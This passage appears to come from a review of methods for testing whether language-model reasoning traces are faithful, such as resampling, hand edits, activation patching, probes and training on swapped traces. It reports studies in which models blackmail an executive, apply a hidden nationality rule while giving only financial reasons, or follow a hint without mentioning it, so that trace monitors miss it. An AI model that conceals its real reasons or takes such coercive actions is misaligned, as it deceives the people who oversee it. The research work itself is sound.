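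Plans score high partly because of how the score is defined. A trace that never mentions anything like threatening Kyle is unlikely to end in a threat. This might be because the missing sentence would have caused the threat, or because the model was already going to do something else.

### Hand edits against sampled ones

In the same blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing, Macar and colleagues inserted sentences that might deter the model, such as expressions of doubt or ethical concern. They wrote the off-policy sentences by hand or took them from other models' traces or the same model's traces in other contexts. For the on-policy sentences, they sampled many possible next sentences at the chosen point and kept those with the intended meaning.

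Off-policy sentences mostly had little effect on the rate of blackmail or whistleblowing. Sampled sentences had larger effects, and for some targets they eliminated the behaviour. Choosing the insertion points at random gave similar results. The researchers also had the text just before and after each insertion classified by its immediate effect, and they repeated this part on mathematics problems.

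| Task | Inserted sentence | No effect | Acknowledged only | Change of plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackmail | Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% |
| Blackmail | Sampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% |
| Whistleblowing | Handwritten | 14.0% | 7.5% | 78.5% |
| Whistleblowing | Sampled | 7.1% | 5.5% | 87.4% |
| Mathematics | Handwritten | 9.2% | 26.2% | 64.7% |
| Mathematics | Sampled | 32.3% | 12.6% | 55.1% |

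On math problems, the models ignored sampled sentences more often than handwritten ones. So hand edits don't always understate a trace's influence, and the warning that they do applies less clearly to arithmetic tests than to decisions like blackmail.

It is also unclear why sampled sentences had more effect in the decision tasks. The same words in the same place have the same effect whoever wrote them, so the difference must lie in the words or the places. The handwritten sentences were generic, such as "Actually, I'm not sure about this." One sampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", came right after a far-fetched idea about Kyle's lover using his passcode. In one continuation, the model then dropped the idea and considered writing to the board. Such a sentence is more relevant than a generic one, as well as more likely. In another test, an AI agent wrote insertions with access to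 the model's log probabilities, and these still had less effect than sampled ones, which suggests that likelihood alone doesn't explain the gap. Sampling can also produce a sentence expressing doubt only where the model sometimes expresses doubt, and its decision may be easiest to change there.

In slides from March 2026, Macar and colleagues suggest that models ignore or overwrite foreign text because they treat it as "not me" or "not relevant". The second explanation fits better with the results of Napa and colleagues, in which models rarely located an edit unless the inserted step was irrelevant.

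### Transplanted traces

Macar and colleagues looked for where along a trace a hint takes effect by pasting progressively longer parts of the trace under a changed question. The mediation tests described earlier paste the complete trace. They gave the distilled 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer, and kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by at least 10 percentage points. For each question, they picked one trace that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They pasted the first sentence of that trace under the question without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, and so on to the end of the trace.

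The model gave the hinted answer more often as it saw more of the trace. The increase was usually gradual, with no jump at any one sentence. The model also wrote "Wait" 30 percent less often when it had the hint. Macar and colleagues call this "nudged reasoning", by which they mean that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to backtrack, and the bias accumulates. If they are right, a monitor looking for a single lie in such a trace won't find one.

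Some of this rise would occur without any hint, because every trace in the test ended in the hinted answer. If a tester resamples from later and later points in any trace that ended in option B, the share of resamples that end in B must climb to nearly 100 percent by the time the trace has reached its conclusion. To isolate the hint's effect, the tester would need to compare these traces with ones that reached the same wrong answer without a hint.

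A personal write-up, *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, comes close to this control. It transplanted the same hinted traces into two smaller models, and then transplanted traces in which the original model had reached the correct answer without a hint. In a 1.5-billion-parameter relative of the original model, hinted traces raised the share of hinted answers from 30 to 93 percent, and unhinted traces raised the share of correct answers from 33 to 91 percent. In Qwen3-1.7B, these shares rose from 30 to 77 percent and from 36 to 84 percent. The smaller models evidently followed whichever kind of trace they received. When Qwen3 resisted a hinted trace, it usually favoured the correct answer already, and it also resisted correct traces on questions where it already favoured a wrong answer, so its resistance is not evidence that it detected the bias.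 The write-up also reports that the 47 entries in the original data contain only 38 different questions.

The transplants still fit Zaman and Srivastava's finding that a trace can carry a hint's influence without mentioning the hint. The gradual rise is evidence against the idea that a single false step causes the whole effect.

The other main case study in *Thought Branches* examines bias that no one deliberately introduced. Qwen3-8B decided whether to interview a candidate for a mid-level IT job, given the same résumé under names that suggested different genders and ethnicities. The researchers generated 500 traces per résumé and name, resampled once from every sentence rather than many times, and grouped similar sentences to average their effects. Reminders that "the question is whether to interview" raised the rate of yes decisions by up to 7.5 percentage points. Sentences that favoured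 a yes were somewhat more common for the Black female candidate than for the White male one (a correlation of 0.25).

In a regression, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for an average of 77.5 percent of the name's effect. This is weaker evidence than the resampled effects, because a regression doesn't show whether a sentence caused a decision or merely accompanied it. The group labels also require caution. The researchers say that calling a candidate overqualified strongly encouraged a no, but "So maybe he's overqualified" is among the most favourable sentences for four of the eight résumés.

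### Frozen traces

The reverse design keeps the trace and changes the question. In the forum post *Do models say what they learn?*, researchers used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter model to approve loans for Canadians and reject Americans. After training, the model followed this rule in about 99.5 percent of 2,000 new cases, but it never gave nationality as a reason and wrote about finances instead. For a 65-year-old whose expenses slightly exceeded their income, it called the deficit no major concern when the applicant was Canadian but cited a high risk of default when the applicant was American.

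The researchers took 1,200 cases in which the trace didn't mention nationality, swapped the nationality in the prompt, froze the old trace, and had the model write a new recommendation after it. About 85 percent of recommendations stayed the same. The model would have reversed nearly all of them if it had written a new trace, so the frozen trace usually outweighed the prompt. They conclude that nationality affects the recommendation mostly through the trace.

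Commenters on the post objected that a frozen trace may already state the conclusion. Many of these traces end with a remark such as that the applicant is likely to repay the loan on time, and the recommendation then does little more than repeat it. One of the researchers then ran two more versions of the experiment. When the model could add to the complete trace before recommending, 75 percent of recommendations stayed the same. In one case it added that the applicant's income was relatively high and switched from reject to accept. When the researcher deleted the second half of each trace and let the model continue, only about 37 percent stayed the same. Half a trace still had some influence, since almost none would have stayed the same with no trace, but in most cases the recommendation followed the prompt.

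Another commenter interpreted the 85 percent differently. The model may decide from the nationality alone, write reasons to match, and then infer the decision from those reasons because that is easier than finding one word in the prompt. On this account, the trace affects the recommendation only as a record of a decision already made, and longer or more varied training might remove the recommendation's dependence on the trace. The experiment can't rule this out because it shows only whether the recommendation follows the trace or the prompt when the two disagree.

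Although the model relies heavily on these traces, a grader would still be right to call them misleading, because they leave out the one fact that determines the model's decisions.

### Cheaper approximations

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The continuations sampled just after one sentence can be reused as those sampled just before the next, but a 144-sentence trace still needs about 14,400 continuations, many of them thousands of tokens long. Macar and colleagues consider the method better suited to offline analysis than to live monitoring.

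AttriCoT, which Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, generates no new text. It splits the question and the response into units, such as sentences, and removes one unit at a time. After each removal, it measures how probable the model finds every later unit, as originally written. It then fits a linear model:

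log P(yₜ) ≈ γₜ + Σ αₛₜ I(xₛ) + Σ βᵣₜ I(yᵣ)

Here log P(yₜ) is the average log probability of the tokens in unit t of the response, xₛ is a unit of the question, yᵣ is an earlier unit of the response, and I is 1 if the unit is present and 0 if not. In the default version, ignoring an optional penalty on large coefficients, βᵣₜ is how much the log probability of unit t falls when unit r is missing. The method runs the model over the text once per unit, so the 144-sentence trace takes roughly 150 runs.

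To evaluate the scores, Wei and colleagues removed the units that each method ranked highest and measured how much the log probability of later text fell. On school mathematics, AttriCoT did 3 to 19 percent better than a version of a masking method from *Thought Anchors*, depending on the model, and 41 to 131 percent better than the best prompt asking a language model to rank the units. The evaluation favours AttriCoT because it uses almost exactly the quantity that AttriCoT measures. Even so, the large gap between AttriCoT and the prompted rankings suggests that reading a trace is a poor way to find the units that shape it.

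AttriCoT keeps the text after a deleted step fixed and measures how much less likely that text becomes, whereas resampling shows what the model would write instead. For example, deleting "17 × 6 = 102" may barely affect the probability of the final "111" if "102 + 9" is still there. As with other deletion methods, the shortened trace may also be one the model would never write.

The masking method in *Thought Anchors* stops the model from using one sentence while it processes the rest, and measures the change in its predictions for later tokens. Its scores agreed only weakly with those from resampling. The average rank correlation was 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Some disagreement was likely because masking measures direct effects and resampling measures total effects, but a tester still can't simply substitute one method for the other.

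Truncation also takes little compute. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut traces from three open models after every sentence and measured the model's confidence in an immediate answer. They used only traces that had clearly helped the model. Confidence typically jumped at a single sentence and then stayed high. The jump came after 13 to 23 percent of the trace for one Gemma model and 43 to 68 percent for gpt-oss-20b. The researchers call the later steps epiphenomenal, meaning that they accompany the answer without affecting it.

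Their own check shows that this claim is too strong. When they altered half the numbers in the later steps of gpt-oss-20b's traces, 28 percent of answers changed. Altering half the numbers before the leap changed 73 percent, but in that test they had removed the later steps, so the model had no second copy of the results. The leap also marks where the answer became available, which, as the base-16 example shows, can be well after the sentence that led the model toward it.

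### Alternatives that samples miss

Resampling estimates the effect of a sentence compared with what the model would probably have written instead. It can't measure the effect of text that never appears in the samples. An alternative with a 1 percent chance of appearing in each continuation will be missing from a batch of 100 about 37 percent of the time, and one with a 1 in 10,000 chance will be missing 99 percent of the time. If a rare remark in a trace would lead a model to blackmail someone, 100 ordinary continuations will probably not contain that remark.

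Resampling also doesn't let the tester choose the error, so it may fail to distinguish the invented model R, which follows its trace, from S, which works from the question. If both write "17 × 6 = 102" almost every time, their answers after resampling will look the same. Even if "17 × 6 = 112" turns up, the filter may discard it, because a sentence-similarity model could easily treat two equations that differ by one digit as equivalent. To tell R from S, the tester has to write 112 into the trace by hand and accept the risk that the model will treat it as text it didn't write.

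## Changing internal activations at a reasoning step

A model may catch an error that a tester writes into its reasoning trace. Activation patching instead changes what the model computes from the trace without changing its text.

A language model turns each token into a long list of numbers, called a vector, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and researchers call the running total the residual stream. Layers also bring in information from earlier tokens, through a process called attention. To use an earlier step, the model has to read the vectors at that step's tokens. A tester can patch them as follows:

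1. Run the model on a counterfactual trace containing "17 × 6 = 112", and save the vectors at the tokens of "112" after some layer L.
2. Run the model on the original trace, which contains "17 × 6 = 102". After layer L, replace the vectors at "102" with the saved ones.
3. Let the model continue.

If the model now answers 121 while the text still reads 102, the vectors at that step carried the number 112 onward. A text edit can't show this, because it changes the step at every layer at once. Patching before the first layer is effectively the same as editing the text, because a vector there reflects little more than the token itself.

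### Patches with a target answer

Several earlier studies patched traces and measured how much worse the model then performed. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *When Chains of Thought Don't Matter*, concluded from their audit that answers are often causally independent of the trace's content. Worse performance shows that the patched tokens matter, but not that a particular step passes on its content. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane therefore used their chains of invented facts to give every patch a target answer.

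They wrote 50 questions for each length from two to six links. The model had to state each intermediate result as "Step k:" followed by an invented name, then give its answer. They kept the runs with a correct answer in the right format, which left 224 of 250 for Qwen3-4B and 120 of 250 for Qwen3-1.7B. For each step, they patched in the vectors from a run where that step produced a different name, and counted how often the final answer changed to the one the new name implied.

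| Intervention on Qwen3-4B | Result |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step, layer 4 | 78.3% reach the target |
| Patch the stated step, layer 8 | 76.9% reach the target |
| Patch the same vectors in at a random position, layer 8 | 11.3% reach the target |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% reach the target |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% change |
| Patch in a name from an unrelated question | 1–15% give that name |
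| Edit the text of the step | 88.2% reach the target |

In the random-position control, putting the new name almost anywhere occasionally worked, but position accounted for most of the effect. The effect disappeared by layer 20 of 36, presumably because the model had already passed information from the step to later tokens.

In Qwen3-4B, patches reached the target 75 to 79 percent of the time at every length. In Qwen3-1.7B, they reached it 54.8 percent of the time overall, falling from 68 percent at two links to 30 percent at six. Text edits to the smaller model's reasoning reached the target 9 to 19 percentage points more often than patches did. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that the weaker model's steps become more decorative as problems get longer. However, two models from one family can't establish a trend with size, and the smaller model's results come from the minority of questions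 it answered correctly.

### What the gap means

On matched items, text edits reached the target 11.4 percentage points more often than patches at layer 8. In 111 cases only the text edit worked, and in 14 only the patch did. The gap was 20.2 points on chains with two links and 6.6 points on chains with six. Since the patches' success rate barely changed with chain length, the gap must have narrowed because text edits became less effective on longer chains.

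Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane interpret the gap as how much text edits overstate faithfulness, partly because of the rereading problem mentioned earlier. But a model also uses an unedited trace by reading it, so a test of whether the model relies on the written step should detect rereading.

Patches can also fail for reasons unrelated to whether the model relies on the step. A patch at layer 8 leaves the original name in the layers below, where later tokens can still pick it up, and the model then has two conflicting versions of the step. When the two names have different numbers of tokens, the researchers have to cut the patch short. Even patching the underlying fact in the prompt reached the target only 83 percent of the time. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane say that patching a step succeeds about 96 percent as often as patching the fact, but their figures for layer 8 give 93 percent. Either way, most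 of the gap also appears when the fact itself is patched, so steps that don't matter can explain little of it.

Editing the text measures the total effect of the written step, while patching measures only the part of that effect carried by certain vectors at a certain layer. A text-edit score is a reasonable upper bound on that part, but it doesn't overestimate the total effect.

Information about a step may also be stored at other tokens. Im and colleagues recovered 11.4 percent of the effect of the suggestion in their prompts by patching only whitespace in Gemma-4-E4B-it, and 16.2 percent by patching whitespace and the question together. These shares are small, but well above those from patching the same number of random tokens. Patching only the words of a step would therefore miss any information the model stores in the line break after it.

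The reverse problem affects tests that paste an old trace under a new question. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) points out that the model recomputes the vectors at every trace token while attending to the new question, so the computation can change even though the words stay the same. The researchers hold that computation fixed by reusing the stored attention values from the old run at every layer. The mediation tests described earlier paste only text, so their "direct effect" includes any influence of the new question that travels through the trace's positions without changing its words.

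### Editing a sum that the model can check

Unlike invented names, arithmetic lets the model use general knowledge to detect a wrong step. In *Schrödinger's CoT*, Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) had GPT-OSS-20B add three-digit numbers, using 256 traces they wrote in a fixed format based on the model's usual traces.

The trace for 111 + 435 splits 435 into hundreds, tens and units, then adds them to 111 one at a time. The steps are "111 + 400 = 511", "511 + 30 = 541" and "541 + 5 = 546", and the trace ends with "So the sum is 546".

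The researchers changed one number, such as the second 511 to 611, and checked whether the next result changed to match (in this case, to 641). Averaged over five steps, the result changed to match 39.3 percent of the time. At "So the sum is", where the model only has to copy the previous number, it copied the altered number about half the time. Kang and colleagues infer that in the other half, the model had already determined its answer independently of the trace. That doesn't follow, because the model might have redone the addition only when it reached the altered number.

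They then let the model write the rest of the trace. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled all 3,072 continuations, and two people labelled 60 of them, which came from only five additions.

| Continuation | What the model does | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction | Points out the error and fixes it | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| Follow-through | Carries the error into a wrong answer | 3.3% | 11.7% |
| Recovery | Adds an extra step that cancels the error | 10.0% | 15.7% |
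| Override | Carries the error forward, then gives the right sum anyway | 13.3% | 6.0% |

Kang and colleagues see correction and follow-through as signs of reasoning, but they acknowledge that a model could make a correction because it already knows the answer.

The researchers regard recovery and override as cases where the model justifies an answer it has already reached. In one example of override, the model wrote "598 + 3 = 601" and then gave the correct sum, 901. The example of recovery is less convincing. When the researchers changed the breakdown of 252 + 175 to begin "252 + 500", the model continued with "− 325" and got 427. It could have found 325 by subtracting the 175 in the question from 500, without first computing the sum.

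### Does the intervention change the mechanism?

Kang and colleagues suspected that the model relies on a step in ordinary runs but stops relying on it after an edit. They tested this on the second addition, where the model followed the edited number only 21.1 percent of the time.

First, they patched the number at one layer at a time instead of changing the text. Patches at layers 5 to 19 mostly produced the altered result, while patches before or after that range mostly produced the original. The researchers suggest that the early layers check the number for inconsistencies, so a patch made after the check goes undetected. A patch in the last layers comes too late to affect the result.

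Next, they controlled the attention pattern, the weights that determine how much each token draws on each earlier one. They recorded these patterns from 20 other additions and forced the model to use them while it processed an edited trace.

| Attention pattern | Follows the edited number |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1% |
| Frozen, from runs with an edit | 14.7% |
| Frozen, from clean runs | 73.3% |

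Kang and colleagues conclude that altering a number causes the model to shift its attention away from it. The edit thus changes the mechanism it was meant to measure, so a step that seems not to affect the answer when edited may affect it in an ordinary run.

Another of their experiments, in an appendix, suggests a simpler description. The number 511 appears twice in the trace, once as a result and once at the start of the next sum. The next result followed the change 9.4 percent of the time when they changed only the first mention, 21.1 percent when they changed only the second, and 100 percent when they changed both. Similarly, the final output never followed a change to only the last mention of the sum, but it followed 99.2 percent of the time when they changed the last two mentions.

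This is overdetermination, and it explains much of the low score. With both copies changed, the trace contained the false statement "111 + 400 = 611", yet the model still wrote 641 next. Disagreement between the copies made the model abandon the trace at that point, but a wrong sum alone did not. A fixed rule, "use the number if its copies agree, and otherwise work it out again", would produce roughly these results. On that account, the edit changes which part of the rule applies, but not the rule itself.

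The higher scores that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane report fit this account, because their format has the model state each intermediate name as its own step, without a running sum that repeats it. A tester who edits a trace should therefore look for other copies of the edited value and change those too.

Positive results from text edits still hold under this criticism, but low scores no longer count as evidence that the trace is decorative. If an edit reliably moves the answer to its target, the edited words can determine the answer, even if the model would otherwise resist such edits. Kang and colleagues' low score of 39.3 percent measures how the model handles traces that contradict themselves, which its ordinary traces rarely do.

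### Artefacts of freezing and patching

Freezing attention forces the model to attend where it would in a clean run, so it can't shift its attention to the other 511 or back to the question. If clean runs draw mainly on the edited position, a high follow rate is then almost guaranteed. The 73.3 percent is useful evidence that they do, but it doesn't show what the model would have answered without the number at that position.

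The run with patterns from edited traces is a good control for general damage, since freezing alone didn't raise the follow rate. However, those patterns suit an edited trace, so the control doesn't reproduce the mismatch that clean patterns create. Results at other steps show that mismatches can do harm. At the first addition, the model often produced random numbers. At the first statement of the final sum, both kinds of frozen pattern gave lower follow rates than no freezing. Kang and colleagues suggest that freezing attention generally damages the model's mechanisms.

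They also subtracted a vector that earlier research had linked to backtracking, which they interpret as "doubt". This raised the follow rate from 21.1 to 56.6 percent, while subtracting random vectors of similar size had no meaningful effect. But the average difference between the vectors in edited and clean runs was small and almost unrelated to the doubt vector. Removing doubt can make a model accept an edit even if the edit didn't add any doubt. The researchers call these results inconclusive.

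Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, explain why patches can mislead more generally. Suppose that all natural vectors of some kind lie within a circle of radius r around the origin. Copying the first coordinate of (r, 0) into (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the origin and so outside the circle. The model has never had to process such a vector. Later layers may ignore the difference, which makes it harmless. But the new vector may also activate a pathway that ordinary inputs never use, and that pathway may produce the behaviour the tester predicted. A patch that has the intended effect is therefore strong evidence that the model can pass content along that route, but weaker evidence that it normally does.

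### Backups inside the model

Overdetermination also occurs among a model's internal parts. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when researchers disabled one attention layer of a language model, another compensated. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same behaviour when researchers disabled individual attention heads (the units that make up an attention layer), though the repair was imperfect and noisy. Self-repair makes a disabled part look less important than it was.

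It is natural to describe this as a backup that switches on after the damage. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that nothing switches on. They studied true-or-false judgements and varied the strength λ of the main signal, with 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one. They found that the contribution E of a downstream part to the correct verdict is roughly a straight line:

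E(λ) = own + γλ

Suppose that own = 1 and γ = −2. In an ordinary run (λ = 1), the part contributes −1, which counts against the verdict. When a tester removes the signal (λ = 0), the part contributes +1 and appears to compensate for the loss, although its rule hasn't changed. Of the 81 parts that Ahmad and colleagues examined in four models, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted to results at three signal strengths also predicted the results at strengths in between.

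This resembles the fixed rule that would explain the two copies of 511, though no one has shown that the same mechanism operates in traces. Under either explanation, testers face the same problem, because the answer doesn't change when they remove a part or step, so what they removed appears to have contributed nothing.

One remedy is to stop the backups from responding. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) disabled the main heads for the task of completing a sentence with the right name, then froze the suspected backups at their outputs from the intact run. Freezing them lowered the model's margin in favour of the right name by a further 0.90, compared with 0.27 for the same number of random heads. Freezing heads chosen by other methods lowered it even more, so a drop shows that the frozen heads matter but not that they are the backups.

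### Is the answer fixed before the trace begins?

Researchers can also look for a shortcut by checking whether the model has the answer before it writes anything. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier, to predict the answer from the model's vectors.

In *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026) used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3; A = ?", which the model solves by writing "B = 5" and then "A = 1 + 5". They trained a separate probe for every token position and layer. In nine models with 3 to 34 billion parameters, the best probe before the trace predicted A correctly only 18 to 26 percent of the time, and B, which takes one addition, 29 to 67 percent of the time. Accuracy for both variables rose above 93 percent during the trace.

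The researchers also patched Qwen2.5-7B, replacing the vectors for one equation at a time with vectors from another problem. Patches in the trace often changed the answer to that of the other problem, while patches in the question hardly ever did. The model depended mostly on the last place where a value it needed appeared in the trace. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the researchers kept the text of the trace fixed. With "B = 5" already written down, the model could take the value from the trace, even if it had relied on the question earlier.

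Kudo and colleagues call the traces faithful reflections of the computation. Their results show that these models work out the answer while writing. But the researchers chose problems that require several steps, and note that the result may not hold for problems that don't.

On easier questions, a model's final answer can be readable before the reasoning trace or early in it. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) looks for yes-or-no answers in the vector at the last token before the trace. Its probe averages the vectors that precede "yes" and those that precede "no", and uses the difference as a direction. According to Kudo and colleagues, a 2025 post of the same title found that such probes could predict answers about sports but did poorly on logical deduction. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) found that the final answer is readable early in the trace on easy questions and emerges gradually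 on hard ones.

How early a model's decision about an action can be predicted also varies. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) could predict whether a model would call a tool, in some cases before it had written any reasoning. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that can choose not to act. Through the first three quarters of the trace, probes did about as well as a text-only baseline (AUROC 0.64 to 0.68, against 0.63), but they reached 0.976 at the end.

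Even when a probe predicts a model's decision early, the trace may still affect it, because the probe may have detected only a leaning that the trace could overturn. Esakkiraja and colleagues also shifted the model's activations along the predicted direction, which flipped its decision in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The new trace often contained a rationalisation of the flipped decision. But because the shift came before the trace, it may have changed the decision by changing what the model wrote.

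A probe used during the trace may also detect the option the model is about to mention rather than its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, point out that just before a model writes a name, its vectors must contain that name, whether or not it is the final answer. They examined traces in which Qwen3.5-4B was about to mention a wrong option before it had named the right one. A probe for the next option mentioned was right 96.6 percent of the time, while a probe for the final answer was right only 22.1 percent of the time, compared with 18.6 percent for guessing. But for Qwen3-8B on general-knowledge questions, the final answer was easier to read than the next option mentioned, so the problem doesn't affect every probe.

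This objection may apply to Kudo and colleagues' high scores during the trace, which rose a few tokens before each value appeared in the text, but it doesn't apply to their low scores before the trace.

### Where corruption stops mattering

If the model settles on an answer partway through its trace, errors after that point should do little harm. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for such a point in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Despite the title, their main test is a text edit. They corrupted one step, deleted everything after it, and measured the model's preference for the correct answer. If m is the model's score for the correct token minus its highest score for any other token, rescaled so that models are comparable, then

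NLDD = 100 × (m_clean − m_corrupt) / |m_clean|

If the margin falls from 4 to 1, the result is 75. A negative value means the corruption made the model more confident in the correct answer.

The paper defines the "reasoning horizon" as the step, excluding the first, where corruption has the largest average effect, and places it 70 to 85 percent of the way through the trace. The reported results vary more than that. The horizon came at step 5 or 6 of 8 in school mathematics, at steps 9 to 11 of 12 in a bracket-matching task, and at steps 11 to 16 of 16 in a logic task. For two of the three models, the horizon in the logic task was the last step, so there were no later steps where the effect could decline. Some step must have the largest effect, so finding a horizon doesn't by itself show that the model stopped using its trace there.

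The deletions also make the result harder to interpret, because corrupting step 2 of 8 removes the six correct steps after it, while corrupting step 7 removes only one. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that a small effect at a late step may mean only that the earlier steps were already enough to produce the answer.

Gemma-2-9B answered 99 percent of the logic questions correctly but had an average NLDD of −52.5 on them. The researchers conclude that the model has a precomputed answer and that the trace distracts from it. But the answers in this task are true or false, and some corruptions insert a negation, as in "No wumpus is a zumpus". If many of the correct answers were "false", an inserted negation could push the model towards the correct answer even if it had not precomputed one.

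Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, shows how much such results depend on where the trace states its answer. Corrupting the last third of each solution to school mathematics problems lowered Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy by 76 percentage points, while corrupting the first or middle third had almost no effect. When Garcia removed the closing line, "The answer is X", and kept the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only 4 points, so the original test had mostly measured whether the model copies the last line. On another set of problems, whose solutions didn't end with the answer, corrupting the first third lowered accuracy the most.

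Garcia also paired correct reasoning with a wrong closing line. Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer every time, Mistral-7B 98 percent of the time, and Qwen2.5-32B only 1 percent of the time. Qwen2.5-32B could answer just 30 percent of the questions without a trace, so it was evidently using the reasoning above the last line. A test that corrupted only that line would not have shown this.

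## Training models on swapped or corrupted traces

A tester can also change the traces a model learns from, train it, and see how well it answers. This addresses a different question from editing a trace at answer time. Write θ for the parameters of a finished model. An edit at answer time keeps θ fixed and compares

p_θ(A | q, t) with p_θ(A | q, t′)

so a difference shows that this model's answers depend on the trace. Changing the training data produces a second model with its own parameters, and the tester compares how often each model answers correctly after writing its own trace.

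Suppose every training question comes with its correct answer but with a trace from some other question, picked at random. The trace then adds nothing to what the question says about the answer. In the training data,

p(A | Q, T) = p(A | Q)

and a model that fits the data well learns to answer from the question alone. If it answers well, a model of that kind can learn the task without meaningful traces. A model trained on ordinary traces may still depend on them, because in its training data the trace does help to predict the answer.

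### Mazes with a checkable trace

Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models to find paths through mazes on a 30-by-30 grid. Their traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps an open list of cells still to explore and a closed list of cells it has finished with. A* ranks each open cell n by

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g(n) is the number of steps from the start and h(n) is an estimate of the steps left, here the horizontal plus the vertical distance to the goal. It repeatedly closes the open cell with the lowest f and adds that cell's neighbours to the open list, until it closes the goal. Each entry in the trace records one such operation, with the cell's coordinates and its two costs.

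A program can check such a trace by replaying it. The checker rejects the whole trace if even one entry enters a wall or closes a cell that isn't on the open list. It also rejects a trace that never reaches the goal or that leads to a different path from the one the model gives as its answer.

The researchers trained models of about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes generated with Wilson's algorithm, which makes mazes without loops. One model learned from true A* traces, one from traces swapped between mazes, and one from solutions alone. The table shows the percentage of mazes each model solved, out of 1,000 test mazes of each kind.

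| Test mazes | No trace | True traces | Swapped traces | True-trace model's correct plans with a valid trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson (as in training) | 10.0 | 79.9 | 83.3 | 97.7 |
| Kruskal (no loops) | 6.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 | 97.2 |
| Depth-first (no loops, long corridors) | 0.0 | 54.0 | 52.6 | 92.0 |
| Drunkard's walk (open caves) | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 | – |

No trace from the swapped model passed the checker, yet the model solved about as many mazes as the true-trace model, and some caves that the true-trace model could not. The gap between the models was wider when the researchers trained them on mazes with randomly placed walls. The swapped model then solved 89.1 percent of new mazes of that kind and 95.4 percent of caves, while the true-trace model solved 56.2 percent and 62.1 percent.

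The link between valid traces and correct plans is tight on familiar mazes, at 97.7 percent, but weakens on longer problems, though Valmeekam and colleagues describe it as loose. They trained another model on traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens. Within that range, 87.9 percent of its correct plans had valid traces, but on mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, only 51.8 percent did. Longer traces have more chances for error, but at a constant error rate the extra length would have lowered the share only to about 78 percent, so the traces must also have become less accurate line by line.

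Reinforcement learning improved the plans without reliably improving the traces. For models trained on Wilson mazes, accuracy on those mazes rose from 79.9 to 89.6 percent with true traces and from 83.3 to 99.5 percent with swapped traces. For the model trained on true traces from mazes with random walls, accuracy on that kind of maze rose from 56.2 to 89.1 percent, but the share of correct plans with a valid trace fell from 81.1 to 43.4 percent.

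The checker tests only whether a trace follows the rules of A*. Reinforcement learning might have taught the swapped model to store something useful in its traces in another form. Editing those traces at answer time would reveal this, even though measuring accuracy and validity would not.

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of true and swapped traces. With 50,000 mazes, accuracy was high when all the traces were true or all were swapped, and lower for mixtures. They suggest that consistent traces matter more than meaningful ones. But a model trained on a mixture has a harder task, since it must use some traces and ignore others, with fewer examples of each kind. So the drop would be unsurprising even if the model trained only on true traces relied heavily on them.

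### Arithmetic with a checkable trace

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment on iGSM, a set of computer-generated word problems. In one problem, each manatee has 18 of one organ, and the number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than that. The trace calculates 3 + 18 = 21 manatees and continues until it reaches the quantity asked for. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so 21 + 18 gives 16.

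Because a program generates each problem, the correct inputs to every step are known. The checker can test whether a trace defines every name, uses the right inputs at each step, gets the sums right, and ends at the right quantity. The researchers trained models with 124 million parameters on problems with up to 15 operations, then tested them on problems with up to 23.

In some training sets, they replaced the opening sentences of each trace with a block of the same tokens in random order. These are the percentages of correct answers:

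| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 100.0 | 98.8 | 83.3 | 58.0 |
| First 10% of sentences shuffled | 99.9 | 98.5 | 83.9 | 60.1 |
| First 30% shuffled | 98.6 | 74.9 | 43.5 | 27.8 |
| First 50% shuffled | 93.5 | 42.9 | 18.4 | 15.0 |
| Swapped | 81.7 | 19.9 | 16.5 | 17.4 |
| None | 87.6 | 24.7 | 18.0 | 17.7 |

A model that always answered 0 would score about 15 percent, because multiplying by zero anywhere in the chain tends to make the final answer zero. On problems with more than 15 operations, the swapped model did little better. Its 82 percent score on familiar problems comes mostly from short ones. It solved nearly every problem with up to four operations, but only 30 percent of those with eleven.

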